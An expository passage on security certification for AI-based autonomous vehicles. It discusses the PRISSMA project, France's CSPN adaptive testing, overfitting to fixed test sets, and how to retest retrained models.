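A fixed set of tests loses value as developers get to know it. PRISSMA's track testers worried that AI-based vehicles might become too closely fitted to official tests, so they varied familiar scenarios by parking a car on the hard shoulder at different angles, standing a pedestrian beside it and putting mud on the lidar. Known tests can also help attackers. Eurosmart (2019), a trade association for the digital security industry, warned that an attacker who learns which tests a certified product has passed will concentrate on whatever the evaluators left out.

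France already has a certificate, CSPN, based on adaptive testing. Experts from an accredited laboratory spend 25 days trying to break a product. They choose the tests, and the national cybersecurity agency reviews their report and can demand more tests. PRISSMA's *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues) proposes a stricter version for automated transport that adds reviews of the product's design and documentation.

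They are more cautious about AI. Since a working attack on a model can be very expensive to develop, the evaluators would survey the published attacks and only minimally assess whether they could work. The developer would help and argue which attacks do not apply. This saves money, but it gives the developer a lot of influence over the part of the evaluation where independent testing is most needed. An evaluator should try at least one attack that the developer has dismissed.

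The CSPN's pass mark measures effort. A certificate means that competent people failed to break the product in 25 days. Nobody can convert this into a success rate, and a better team might have broken it in ten. The result is still useful to a manufacturer, because the feasibility rating in a TARA is meant to estimate the effort an attack would take.

Frequent updates make either result short-lived. Bannour and colleagues propose a product certificate that lasts five years if the developer reports every month on newly discovered vulnerabilities. The certificate covers only the exact version tested, and changing one byte creates a new version. The evaluator and developer would then assess which tests the change affects and repeat only those. This works for ordinary code but not for a retrained model, because they cannot tell from the new weights which perception tests to repeat.

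A practical plan for the motorway pilot is to run the full fixed set on every new model and bring in adaptive testers once a year, or when a sensor or the model's design changes. The laboratory can keep part of the set secret and renew it regularly, so manufacturers cannot train on all of it. It also adds each attack the adaptive testers discover, so the pattern that still worked against model 43, for example, would become a standard test for model 44.

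The fixed set can have a numerical pass mark, reported with the attack, the conditions and the number of trials. A car should fail the adaptive test if the testers find one repeatable attack with a dangerous effect. If they find nothing, their report should state how many people tried, for how long and with what access, and leave out any percentage.
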